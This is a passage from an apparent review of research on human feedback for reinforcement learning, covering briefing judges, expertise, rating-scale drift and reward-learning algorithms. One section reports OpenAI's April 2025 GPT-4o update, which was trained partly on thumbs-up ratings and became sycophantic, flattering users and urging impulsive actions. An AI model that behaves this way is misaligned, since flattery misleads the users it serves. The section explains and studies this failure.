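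The paper finds no significant difference between the two backgrounds, and calls this encouraging for non-expert users. On the cart, agents taught by people without the background scored slightly higher on average (649 against 614). On the pendulum, they scored far lower (328 against 642). With so few people, chance could easily produce even a twofold difference (p = 0.23). The result agrees with Knox and Stone's observations of the four Mountain Car trainers who had no computer science background, but neither experiment is large enough to rule out a substantial disadvantage.

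Skill at a task also does not reliably predict who will teach it well. Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019) tested this with simulated teachers in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*. A robot had to wipe a table while moving a cup out of the way, and could finish by a shorter or a longer sequence of steps. One teacher had practised mostly the shorter sequence and earned more reward than a second teacher, which had explored both about equally. But learners advised by the second teacher earned more reward and improved faster than those advised by the first.

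The specialist had never visited some of the situations a learner might get into, so it had no sound basis for advising on them. These teachers were programs that recommended the next action, so the finding doesn't carry over directly to people who judge clips. But it fits the idea that a judge needs to know the range of possible behaviour, including bad behaviour. Someone who has only performed a task well may have seen little of what a beginner does.

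People's claims of expertise can be unreliable too. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of text annotation, people judged whether "they" was singular or plural. Crowdworkers who said they had expertise in the English language were right 68.5% of the time, and those who said they had none were right 69.0% of the time. Local students with relevant training scored 80.8%, even though English was their second language. The paper's explanation is that the recruitment website's description of English-language expertise didn't make clear that it meant linguistics. The students may also have paid more attention, since careless work is a known risk with crowdworkers.

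A crowd can come close to an expert when its members share the basic knowledge a task needs. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowdworkers proficient in German labelled possible hate speech from TikTok, and an expert then labelled 120 of the same items without seeing their answers. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of the items, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the expert's agreement with individual crowdworkers averaged 0.65, while the crowdworkers' agreement with one another averaged only 0.47. We would expect this if the crowdworkers understood the question roughly as the expert did but made scattered errors.

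Neither of these text studies had people judge a language model's answers. Gehrmann (2025) discusses such judgements in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* and is less optimistic about novices. Drawing on earlier studies, he argues that existing reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, so only the highest-quality judgements can improve them further. He adds that it is notoriously hard to hire people with the expertise to judge long texts. If he is right, a novice's judgements may be reasonable and still not improve a modern reward model. However, his paper surveys earlier work to argue a position and doesn't itself compare novices with experts.

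Experts don't start with a shared standard either. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) describes paying specialists $250 an hour to judge answers from models that work with both text and images. Three specialists judged whether each answer was correct, and at first all three agreed on 61% of the answers. After the researchers improved the instructions, for example by telling the specialists to focus on major errors, the figure rose to 75%. Some of the difference between experts and novices in other studies may therefore come from how well each group was briefed.

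*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) argues that expert answers shouldn't count as the truth in this field. Its three experts each gave 1,050 judgements of conversations meant to offer support, and they had reasonable disagreements. The paper therefore tests whether crowdworkers and language models agree with the experts about as well as the experts agree with one another. Neither a comforting reply nor a backflip has a reward function to check feedback against, so how much worse a novice's feedback is depends partly on whose judgement it is compared with.

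### When nobody briefs the judges

According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), in 2022 Anthropic deliberately left it mostly to its crowdworkers to decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. But the company had chosen these workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, and they knew that judging was their job. Someone who presses the thumbs-up button in ChatGPT has not been selected or briefed, and may not be thinking about training at all.

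OpenAI used these reactions in an update to GPT-4o released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers, and that this probably amplified the shift.

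The users weren't necessarily careless. They knew whether they liked an answer, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually does mean that something went wrong. But they lacked the intended standard, the Model Spec, which is OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy. They also couldn't easily foresee the effects of many such answers over time, much like someone judging a clip that ends before the car reaches the wall. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

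The episode also produced an accidental comparison of experts and ordinary users. Before the release, experienced model designers at OpenAI who knew the Model Spec well tested the new version, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. The small number of users who tried it reacted positively, and the automated evaluations looked good. OpenAI sided with the users and the evaluations, and later called that the wrong decision.

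The experts' advantage was modest. They noticed a problem that the users' ratings did not show, but could not say exactly what it was. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

We can't tell from this case how much damage the thumbs data did, because the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and has not published a comparison of the same update with and without the user signal. Still, OpenAI identifies a plausible systematic error, because many people like to hear that they are right, and ChatGPT's enormous number of users does not correct it.

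### How few methods meet a novice

Researchers could estimate much better how much worse novices' feedback is if they routinely tested their methods on novices. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* reviews 45 studies of preference learning published between 2012 and 2024. Only 22 of them tested the proposed method on people other than the authors, and about nine of those 22 (41%) included non-experts.

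The groups were usually small as well. Four of the 22 studies did not report how many people took part. Among the other 18, the median was 19 people, and the largest group was the 143 people Knox and colleagues recruited for the delivery game. None of the studies described its participants' age, education and background in enough detail to show whom the results might apply to.

The review left out theoretical papers, unpublished preprints and all research on language models, so its figures apply mainly to robots and games. The figures also make the evidence on novices look stronger than it is, because a study can include non-experts without comparing them with anyone who knows the task. White and colleagues made that comparison, but with only one expert.

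## Is a written description enough, or do people need examples and practice?

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had contractors teach most of their simulated robots. They describe the contractors' entire preparation as one or two sentences per task, but the full instructions, printed in an appendix, were much longer. The contractors then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, taking three to five seconds over each pair, or between 30 minutes and five hours in all. If this little preparation is enough, longer lessons waste people's time, but the results depended on the task.

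### The instruction sheet

The basic rule was to "select the one in which better things happen". For Cheetah, a single line explained that "better" meant moving to the right as fast as possible. Other robots needed ranked criteria. For Ant, which walks on four legs, standing upright came first. If neither robot managed that, the one with the higher body won, and speed only broke ties between robots that were both up or both down. For Hopper, moving left was worse than not moving at all. For Reacher, an arm that has to bring a green dot to a red one, the rule was subtler. An arm that stayed at a middling distance throughout the clip should beat one that was close for part of it and far away for the rest.

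Contractors could also answer "tie" or "can't tell". The program recorded a tie as an equal preference and discarded every "can't tell", so a person who didn't understand a clip could say so without adding a misleading preference to the data.

For the video games, the instruction sheet began with an order in capitals to play the game for five minutes, because short clips often don't show a newcomer what a game is about. It then listed good and bad events for each game in one line. A short question-and-answer section covered awkward cases. For example, a clip in which the agent is already dead at the start counted as average play. So even this briefing, which is known for being light, included practice where the task was hard to follow.

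The sheet also included the instruction "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip," and contractors were to ignore how the agent got into its situation. This amounts to asking them to judge by partial return, as the program assumed people do. They also had to ignore what they expected to happen next, even if a car was about to hit a wall.

### Where a few lines were enough

On the robot tasks, 700 human answers were typically as effective as 350 to 700 answers from a simulated teacher. In the games, 5,500 human answers did about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of simulated answers, and often matched a simulated set 40% smaller. Three tasks did not fit this pattern.

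The agent learned the Ant task better from people's feedback than from the simulated teacher's. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the instruction about standing upright. The hidden reward function included a similar bonus, but it was cruder and helped less.

In Q*bert, the player hops between blocks to change their colour and must avoid enemies and the edge. With human feedback, the agent never learned to get past the first level, and the researchers suspect that short clips of the game are confusing. If the contractors followed the sheet, they knew the rules and had played for five minutes. A fuller description would probably not have helped much, because someone who knows the rules still can't see what happened before a 1.7-second clip.

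In Enduro, a racing game, an agent trained on the contractors' feedback outperformed one trained by a similar algorithm on the game's real score. An agent that drives at random rarely passes another car, so it gets little reward at first if only cars passed count. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car. This came from their own understanding of racing, not from the one-line description, and it happened to help. But in experiments that Ibarz and colleagues ran a year later, similar encouragement for promising moves trapped agents in pointless loops.

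These comparisons use one training run per task with human feedback and averages of three or five runs with simulated feedback. They also don't isolate the effect of the briefing, since nobody tested Q*bert with a longer briefing or Enduro without the five minutes of play. But they suggest that a line of text works when the goal is visible in every clip, as it is for Swimmer, which contractors judged by how fast it moved to the right.

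The wording of that line can matter a lot. For Breakout, the 2017 sheet listed hitting the ball with the paddle before breaking the blocks. In the later experiments, contractors prioritized hitting the ball over scoring. If they had a similar sheet, they may have been following its instructions.

### What a longer briefing adds

Contrasting examples show a newcomer the range of behaviour. Words such as "fast" or "fluent" mean little to someone who has never seen the best and worst an agent can do. This is presumably why White and colleagues showed their newcomers videos of desired and undesired movement. A ranked list of typical behaviours also settles trade-offs in advance, as in the Ant instructions. People who do the task themselves learn how the environment responds, including delays and dead ends that a description might omit.

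Practice with feedback can expose misunderstandings that people don't know they have. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed the most elaborate practice in this literature for their delivery game. Participants first compared six pairs of clips without guidance. The researchers then taught them a rule for choosing, walked them through a worked example and gave them six more pairs, with an explanation after every answer, right or wrong. They then warned participants how *not* to choose and gave them another six pairs with explanations. All the practice used maps that weren't in the main study.

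A comprehension quiz doesn't teach much, but it shows how well the rest of the briefing worked. In two of their experiments, 79 people received only the basic lesson, which explained the rules and had them drive the van on maps that introduced one or two ideas at a time. The researchers excluded 42 of them (53%) for scoring below 3.5 out of 6 on the quiz or for preferring a clip in which the van hit a sheep. Some were surely careless rather than confused. Either way, about half of these paid volunteers were unfit to judge a game with a handful of rules, even after a clear description and hands-on practice.

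The additional training may have helped, though not consistently. The researchers excluded only 1 of the 11 people who learned to compare the best final scores still within reach. They excluded 9 of the 19 who learned to add up the score so far, the same as in the group without extra training. This may be because people have to learn the whole game to work out what a van can still earn, but not to add up past rewards. The groups are so small that this is only a guess.

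Recent projects on language models combine several of these elements. For *MENLO* (2025), which collected judgements of how native-like a model's answers sound in 47 languages, expert annotators attended live training sessions and took practice tests on tone, fluency and local knowledge. Anyone who agreed with the researchers' answers less than 80% of the time had to retrain. An outside supplier also prepared a walkthrough video and extra quizzes for its workers. *Help Me Write a Story* (2025) found that people needed specific training to judge a model's comments on fiction. It required annotators to complete a tutorial with examples, then a quiz on three stories that experts had already marked. The researchers still had to replace about 360 responses from annotators who failed regular checks. Neither project reports a comparison with untrained judges, so neither can show which parts of the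 preparation were worth the effort.

### Instructions, examples and videos compared

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) compared types of briefing. They asked people recruited online to read five short texts and decide whether a person or GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, had written each one. Untrained readers were right 49.9% of the time, no better than chance, yet they chose "definitely" for about half of their answers. They mostly looked at spelling, grammar and style, which GPT-3 already handled fluently, and different readers cited the same feature as evidence for opposite conclusions.

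Another 1,170 people did the same task after one of three types of short training. One group read instructions to look for repetition and factual errors and not to rely on grammar or style. A second group practised on three texts and saw the right answer with an explanation after each guess. A third group practised on pairs of texts, one written by a person and one by the model, with the same explanations.

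All three briefings raised accuracy a little, but only the practice examples made a statistically significant difference. Even they raised it only to about 55%, or one more correct answer in twenty. The gain was largest for stories (8.6 percentage points), followed by recipes (6.2) and news (1.9), but it wasn't significant for any one kind of text alone. Clark and colleagues suggest that the examples corrected a belief that machines can't write creatively. If so, the examples helped by showing people the range of what a model can do.

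This is modest support for examples over instructions. Three examples are very few, and spotting machine-written text differs from judging whether text is good. But every question in the experiment had a right answer, so the researchers could measure whether a briefing improved people's judgement or only made them agree more with each other.

Cakmak and Takayama (2014), in *Teaching People How to Teach Robots*, found a larger effect on a practical skill. They left 30 newcomers alone with a two-armed robot, which people program by moving its arms and speaking commands. Everyone had a one-page manual. Ten people also had a step-by-step written tutorial, and another ten also had a 3-minute-36-second video of someone carrying out the same steps. The table shows how many people in each group programmed each skill successfully and how many called for help.

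| | Move a bottle | Take it from a shelf | Pass it between hands | Fold a towel | Called for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual only | 7 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Manual and tutorial | 7 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Manual and video | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

The tutorial and the video covered the same commands and took people about the same time. But all ten people watched the whole video, while only two of ten finished the tutorial. The robot often misheard commands, which made a written sequence of steps hard to follow. The video also conveyed things that people overlooked in the manual. One person with only the manual called for help to ask whether they were allowed to touch the robot, although the manual explained how to release and move its arms.

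The video didn't replace trial and error. People who watched it programmed the first skill in about 4 minutes instead of 12, but watching took nearly 6 minutes, and they saved almost no time over the whole session. Cakmak and Takayama warn that the benefit may be superficial. The video clearly did prevent failures and spare people a discouraging start. These participants were operating a robot, though. Someone who judges clips has fewer controls to learn but needs to understand more about what good behaviour looks like.

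The closest test of teaching people how to judge comes from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who also measured how the resulting agents performed. With ten people in each group, those who practised a rule for choosing followed it significantly more closely than those given only the basic lesson. Teaching people to compare the best final scores within reach also produced near-optimal driving more often. The agents drove worse when people were taught to add up the score so far, which the researchers attribute to a known weakness of learning from partial return. Training can therefore make people follow a rule more closely without making their feedback more useful. Every group had the same lesson about the task and only the judging rule varied, so the experiment did not measure the value of that lesson.

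### What carries over to the next task

General habits of good teaching seem to transfer between tasks, so people may need less briefing for each new one. But they don't necessarily discover these habits on their own. In *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2010) observed that people without instruction taught a robot a concept inefficiently, but could teach it much faster with a strategy the researchers gave them.

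Moorman, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Experience on a User's Ability*, followed 28 people as they taught a robot arm by hand in four settings, such as packing boxes and setting a table. After each setting, participants watched an expert's video on how to divide that task into reusable steps. From one setting to the next, they divided the work better, took less time and recorded fewer redundant steps, even though they hadn't yet seen the video for the new task. The researchers varied the order of the settings, so the improvement wasn't due to easier tasks coming last. However, everyone both practised and watched videos, so either could be responsible. In earlier work that Moorman and colleagues describe, only a video about the same task had helped.

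Knowledge of a particular task transfers less reliably. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *More than a Judge*, studied 20 people who test new apps and write reports on them. Ten first worked on a management system and received feedback from a program built on language models, which pointed out unclear writing and functions they had failed to test. They then tested a shopping app, as did the other ten, who had received no feedback. The first group's reports scored 87.5 out of 100 for writing, against 79.0 for the second, although the groups had started level. The first group tested slightly fewer of the app's functions, 90.0% against 93.4%.

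Outliers affect both results. Wang and colleagues point out that without one very low scorer, the first group's coverage would be 94.1%, just ahead of the second group's. But the second group also had an outlier, whose writing scored 41. Without that person, the gap in writing would shrink from 8.5 points to about 4. The program that gave the feedback also marked the reports, so people may partly have learned what raises its marks. This is less worrying because an earlier study found that its marks agreed well with the average of six experts' marks.

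The low scorer in the first group shows how feedback can fix a piece of work without fixing the tester's understanding. This tester covered 11% of the management system's functions at first and 74% after the program listed what was missing. Coverage was 53% on the shopping app, where there was no list, and 47% on a third app. Writing clearly takes much the same skill for every app, but testers have to discover each app's functions separately.

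Training people to judge by a rule had a similar limit. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained participants on the delivery game, then moved them to a game with different rewards, in which a spaceship has to reach the Earth. People who had learned to add up the score so far still did so. People who had learned to estimate the best final score followed that rule no more closely than an untrained group, and reported more trouble concentrating. Estimating what an agent can still achieve requires knowledge of the new game, and the researchers suspect that learning the game on top of the rule was exhausting. The untrained group was also already quite close to the rule, which left less room to improve. Even so, both kinds of training led to better agents in the new game.

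Feedback during the work may help more than a single lesson beforehand, but the evidence is mixed. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) compared two groups over about a year as they wrote test conversations for chatbots that answer from documents. One group worked in the researchers' organisation and heard from them directly. The other received all instructions and comments through an outside company's representative. The group with direct contact wrote better conversations, but fewer and less varied ones. The groups were also hired differently, and one was paid by the hour and the other by the task, so contact may not be the main cause of these differences.

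### Whose goal does the agent learn?

The loss of variety suggests a possible drawback of close guidance. If the experimenter has to tell people which behaviours are better, their answers may simply repeat the experimenter's goal. The experimenter would then have paid for thousands of answers that all express one opinion, and the reward model would reflect none of the teachers' own judgement.

In Ant, for example, the human teachers did better than the simulated one, but the researchers had the idea of putting an upright posture first. The Reacher rule is a clearer example, because someone left to their own judgement might well prefer the arm that reached the target for a while. Suppose one arm is at distances 0 and 2 from the target at two moments, and another is at distance 1 both times. Their average distance is the same, but squaring the distances gives the first arm a penalty of 4 and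 the second a penalty of 2. Christiano and colleagues note that their hidden reward functions were quadratic, so the instruction pushed judges towards what such a function would favour.

This matters only if the teacher is supposed to contribute a goal. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' judgement to new cases from annotators who provide evidence of their own. In the first role, an annotator's feedback should reflect the designers' goal, which is useful when that goal is easy to describe but hard to code. The wearer of a powered exoskeleton is in the second role. If an engineer ranks the gaits first, the wearer's answers may no longer reveal which gait is comfortable.

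*MENLO* falls between the two. Its researchers needed people who knew what sounds natural in their own language, but they accepted expert annotators only if they scored at least 80% on a test marked against the researchers' own answers. The test examples were in English, so judgements about other languages, such as Korean, were left to the people who speak them. The pass mark can still impose the researchers' strictness about tone on everyone, and it can send people back for retraining when they understand the task but disagree with the answers.

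The usual reply is that a briefing can teach people how a task works without teaching them what to value. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues take this position. They want to change how people turn their goals into choices without changing the goals. Mountain Car shows that this is possible in principle. People who learn that the car has to roll backwards to gather speed reverse their judgment of that move, but they still want the car to reach the top of the hill. They could have reached the new judgment from their own goal and the facts. In Ant, by contrast, no fact about the robot's joints implies that standing upright matters more than speed to someone who just wants the robot to get to the right.

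Real briefings seldom separate how a task works from what counts as success. The delivery game's quiz has six questions, and the full-credit answer to every one depends partly on what things cost or what counts as success. Even the question about driving into a house, which mostly tests whether participants know if the van can pass through, requires them to know that the attempt uses fuel. The researchers had a good reason to teach everyone the same reward function, because they wanted to measure how well a program recovered it. But their experiments can't show whether a goal that people brought with them would survive the training. Playing a video game for five minutes also teaches people about goals, because they can see from the on-screen score what the game's designers valued.

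Leaving people without a briefing doesn't guarantee that their answers are their own. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often have no settled opinion and construct one on the spot from cues in the situation. If so, even the wording of the question would shape their answers. In two collections of human feedback on language models, they found that people's inconsistencies leaned in particular directions instead of canceling out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

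That weakens the objection without removing it, because a ranked list of behaviours is a much stronger cue than a neutral question. The 2017 instruction sheet includes two versions of Enduro, one in which the car should pass as many others as it can and one in which it should stay level with them. The road, the controls and the five minutes of practice are the same, but that single line of instruction makes a clip of a car overtaking good in the first version and bad in the second. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would give one group only the facts and the practice, give another group the ranking as well, and compare both their answers and the agents they train.

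## How do people set their own standard of good and bad?

Instructions can explain what to look for, but they seldom specify how much of it counts as "good". Suppose the instructions for Cheetah say that faster is better, and a clip shows it running at half its top speed. One person calls the clip good and another calls it neutral. They may agree completely about the goal and about which of any two clips is better, and differ only in their standard, meaning where they draw the lines between ratings. Without information about those lines, a program that receives the rating "good" can't determine whether the run was excellent or only better than falling over.

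A running coach already has a standard from years of watching runners. Someone new to Cheetah has nothing to compare the first clip with, so they have to form a standard largely from the clips they watch.

### The clips set the scale

Psychologists have a simple and well-tested account of how this happens, called range-frequency theory. Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, writes it as a weighted average:

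Judgement = w × range value + (1 − w) × frequency value

The range value is how far up an item lies between the lowest and highest items the person has in mind. The frequency value is the share of those items that rank below it. The weight w is between 0 and 1, and the result runs from 0 (the bottom of the rating scale) to 1 (the top). The formula has fitted ratings of lifted weights, the size of squares and the sweetness of lemonade.

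In one of Parducci's experiments, people turned over cards to win small sums of money and rated how satisfying each win was, from 1 to 7. One group won between 1 and 21 cents, with large wins more common. The other group won between 7 and 27 cents, with small wins more common. The average win was 14 cents in both groups, but the first group's average rating was 4.5 and the second's was only 3.4. With w set at 0.5, the theory predicts 4.5 and 3.5.

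The same arithmetic shows how a person's judgements could shift as they watch an agent learn. Suppose a newcomer's first ten Cheetah clips have speeds of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. The clip at speed 3 is three quarters of the way up the range and faster than eight of the ten clips. With w at 0.5, its judgement is (0.75 + 0.80) / 2, or about 0.78. If the person divides the scale into equal thirds, that is "good". The agent then improves, and the next twenty clips have speeds between 5 and 10. A run at speed 3 is now 0.30 of the way up the range and faster than only 8 of the 30 clips, so its judgement falls to 0.28, which is "bad", even though what the person wants has not changed.

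This example assumes that people keep updating the range and the frequencies. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* supports that assumption for colours. It reports two experiments in which people's boundary for calling something blue shifted when blue items became more or less frequent. Range-frequency theory could predict both the size and time course of the shift, but so could another explanation, in which people keep adjusting an internal criterion. Clips of a running robot are more complicated than colours or coins, so the size of the effect may differ, but there is little reason to expect newcomers to be unaffected.

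### From a grade to a reward

People's standards differ, so a program that learns from ratings has to account for those differences. White and colleagues do this by estimating the dividing lines between rating levels from the ratings themselves.

Their program begins with the reward model's current guess about each clip. It adds up the predicted rewards within the clip, counting later rewards slightly less, to get a predicted return. It then rescales the returns so that the worst rated clip gets 0 and the best gets 1:

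x = (return − lowest return) / (highest return − lowest return)

Next, the program sorts the clips by x and places the boundaries between grades so that each band holds as many clips as the person put in that grade. If the person called five clips bad, the boundary between bad and neutral goes halfway between the x values of the fifth and sixth lowest clips.

Finally, the program computes how likely the person was to give a clip each grade. For a grade whose band runs from a lower boundary L to an upper boundary U, it calculates

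score = exp(−k × (x − L) × (x − U))

and divides by the total of these scores over all grades. Inside the band, one bracket is positive and the other negative, so the score is above 1. Outside the band it is below 1. The number k sets how sharply the probabilities change, and a smaller k allows for noisier ratings.

Suppose ten clips have rescaled returns of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.45, 0.55, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, and k is 30. A strict person and a lenient person rate all ten, and the program is fitted to each person separately. The table shows what the program computes for the clip with a rescaled return of 0.55.

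| | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Clips rated bad, neutral, good | 5, 3, 2 | 2, 3, 5 |
| Boundary between bad and neutral | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Boundary between neutral and good | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Probability of "bad" | 0.217 | 0.001 |
| Probability of "neutral" | 0.775 | 0.218 |
| Probability of "good" | 0.009 | 0.781 |

The most likely rating is "neutral" for the strict person and "good" for the lenient one, with almost the same probability, so the same ten returns can fit both sets of ratings. Training adjusts the network to make the person's actual ratings more probable, and the program recalculates the boundaries as the predictions change.

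Strictness still affects what the agent can learn. Among the five best clips, the strict person gives different grades to the two clips in six of the ten possible pairs, while the lenient person calls all five good. A lenient newcomer's ratings therefore become less informative as the agent improves and most of its clips get the top grade. White and colleagues acknowledge that such lopsided ratings can harm learning.

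The method also loses much of the absolute meaning of a grade. White and colleagues recommend ratings partly because, unlike preferences, they can show that two clips are both bad. But the program sets the boundaries between grades by counting clips, within a range set by the clips rated so far. A "good" clip is then roughly one in the top share of what this person has seen. If the person has only seen Cheetah shuffle, the best shuffle scores 1.

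Strictness matters more in a later method from the same group. *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) learns the reward in the same way, but also pushes the agent's behaviour away from every clip below the top grade, most strongly from those with the lowest grade. In the example, the strict person's grades would push the agent away from eight of the ten clips, and the lenient person's from only five.

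Everything above depends on fitting each person separately. If the program pooled the twenty ratings from the table, it would count 7 bad, 6 neutral and 7 good, and put the boundaries at 0.30 and 0.70. The clip at 0.55 would then have a 95% probability of "neutral" and only 4% of "good". The lenient person's honest rating of "good" would look like a mistake, and training would raise that clip's return to fit it.

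Feedback on language models often comes from many people. *PEBS* (2026) describes how some annotators use only part of a scale from 0 to 100, others stretch it, and others start from a higher or lower baseline. A reward model trained on the pooled scores fits an average rater who matches none of the actual people. *PEBS* proposes estimating a separate stretch and shift for each person, and pulling these estimates towards the group's so that a few odd scores don't count for too much.

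### How many grades?

More grades let a person express finer distinctions but require more dividing lines. White and colleagues tested every number of grades from two to eight on Cheetah, with three training runs for each. Agents did better with three to seven grades than with two or eight. White and colleagues suggest that people can easily attach a meaning to each of a few grades but find it hard to keep eight apart consistently.

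One of the authors gave all of those ratings, so the test shows what suited a single expert. A newcomer might be able to use fewer grades, or might not notice the difference. The 20 newcomers in the group's user study used only two grades, which was one of the worst settings when the author gave the ratings.

Too many grades can lead to worse agents even when the rater is perfectly consistent, at least with this algorithm, so human difficulty may not be the whole explanation. White and colleagues also ran tests with a simulated teacher, which applies grades consistently. More grades led to better agents on Walker, a two-legged robot, but worse ones on the four-legged Quadruped. White and colleagues think the worse results may be due to where they had placed the simulated teacher's boundaries between grades.

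*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* supports that reading. It compares the same algorithm with a newer one, R4, on the reaching arm, using simulated ratings and different numbers of grades. The older algorithm's results depended heavily on the number of grades, while R4's hardly changed. With an algorithm like R4, people could perhaps choose whatever number of grades they find natural.

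### Learning from the order of the grades

R4 does without boundaries. It takes one clip from each grade, ranks the clips by predicted return, and checks whether the ranks match the grades. Suppose it draws a bad clip, a neutral clip and a good clip, which should have ranks 0, 1 and 2. The reward model currently predicts returns of 3.2 for the bad clip, 1.0 for the neutral one and 4.5 for the good one. The predicted ranks are therefore 1, 0 and 2. The loss is the average squared difference between rank and grade:

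((1 − 0)² + (0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)²) / 3 = 0.67

Training changes the network to reduce this loss, which reaches 0 when the neutral clip's return rises above the bad clip's. Ordinary ranks are whole numbers, so a tiny change in a return usually doesn't affect them. R4 uses a smooth approximation of the ranks (about 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5 in this example) so that training can follow small improvements.

R4's loss depends only on the order of the grades. A strict person and a lenient person can both reach a loss of 0 with the same returns, as they could under the older method's boundaries. But R4 doesn't require clips with the same grade to have similar returns. According to *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, the older method pulls the returns within a grade towards the middle of its band. This is roughly true of middle grades, but the formula doesn't support it for the top grade.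 With the strict person's boundaries, the probability of "good" is about 0.90 at the top of the scale and 0.75 in the middle of the band.

R4 can also accept new grades during a session, which suits newcomers who don't yet know how good or bad the agent can get. Its user study made full use of this feature. The eight participants read a description of the goal and a ranked list of typical behaviours, then rated clips of Reacher, Hopper or both. From worst to best, the list for Hopper was falling at once, standing briefly before a fall, hopping once, and hopping several times in a row. The list for Reacher ranked staying near the target throughout above touching it repeatedly, and slow, controlled movement above fast, unstable movement.

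Participants could then practise on as many clips as they liked to get to know the range of behaviour. They chose how many grades to use, with a minimum of two. If they saw a clip worse than one they had already given the lowest grade, they could add a lower grade, such as −1. They could replay clips, and the instructions encouraged them to skip any they weren't confident about. Reacher clips were 50 steps long, which was a full attempt. Hopper clips ran for up to 200 steps because 50 had proved too short to judge.

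These options address the problem that Parducci describes. Practice lets a person see much of the range before any rating counts. If a later clip is unexpectedly bad, the person can extend the scale instead of squeezing all the earlier clips into fewer grades. The study didn't compare these options with a fixed scale or with no practice, so how much they help is unknown.

Participants used between 4 and 12 grades, about six on average. Some put only one clip in a grade. R4 draws a clip from every grade each time, so that clip would appear in every draw, and a careless rating of it could do more harm than usual.

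Each person rated 159 clips for Reacher or 115 for Hopper, and the researchers used a random 100 of each person's ratings. They trained five reward models on those ratings, then trained an agent with each model. The agents trained with R4 outperformed those trained with the older method. On Reacher, where scores are negative and 0 is best, their final scores averaged −27.7, compared with −44.6 for the older method. On Hopper, they averaged 1,410, compared with 724. Differences this large would rarely arise by chance (p < 0.006). But the comparison put the older method at a disadvantage, because it is sensitive to the number of grades and some of these people used far more than the three to seven that had worked best for it.

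*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* shows its small gap between human and simulated ratings only for Reacher. The Reacher agents were not especially good in absolute terms. The clips people rated averaged −13.3, so if the agents' and clips' scores are calculated in the same way, the typical trained agent did worse than the typical clip.

The study provides little evidence about novices, because six of the eight participants gave their expertise as reinforcement learning, artificial intelligence or machine learning, and a seventh worked in another area of computing. Some may well have seen Reacher and Hopper before. Participants reported a low workload, averaging 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, but people who already know how these robots move would find the work easier. The first three participants didn't fill in the workload survey, because the researchers introduced it partway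 through the study.

Participants often gave different grades to clips with nearly the same score. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* takes this as a sign that people value things that the simulator's reward function leaves out. That is plausible, since the instructions described slow movement as good, but a person whose standard changed during the session would produce the same pattern. The researchers would have had to show some clips twice to distinguish these explanations, and they report no such test.

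### A standard that moves

All twenty ratings in the table, strict and lenient, could also have come from one person who was lenient at first and became strict after watching the agent improve. The program would receive the same 7 bad, 6 neutral and 7 good ratings as when it pooled two people, and would make the same mistake. Fitting each person separately would no longer solve the problem.

R4 does no better. An early clip with a return of 0.55 is "good" under the lenient standard, while a later clip with a return of 0.8 is "neutral" under the strict one. R4 would push towards ranking the weaker clip above the stronger one. If this happens often, the reward model learns to favour the agent's earlier behaviour.

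The harm from this drift depends on the order of the clips. If the person rates a fixed set of clips in random order, any kind of clip is equally likely to appear in the lenient half or the strict half. If bad scores 0, neutral 1 and good 2, the two worst clips in the table then average 0, the next three 0.5, the next three 1.5 and the two best 2. These averages rank the clips correctly and separate them more finely than either standard alone. When clips come from an agent that is still learning, early clips are mostly poor and late clips mostly better, so random order is impossible and the drift doesn't average out.

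One version of R4, for learning agents, deliberately changes the grades. It starts with several grades for poor clips and merges them into one low grade once the agent does better. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* compares this to "response shift", a term from health research for patients changing the internal standard by which they rate symptoms such as fatigue. But in these tests a simulated teacher supplied the ratings and the program had the exact timing of each grade change, whereas a person may not notice that their own standard has changed.

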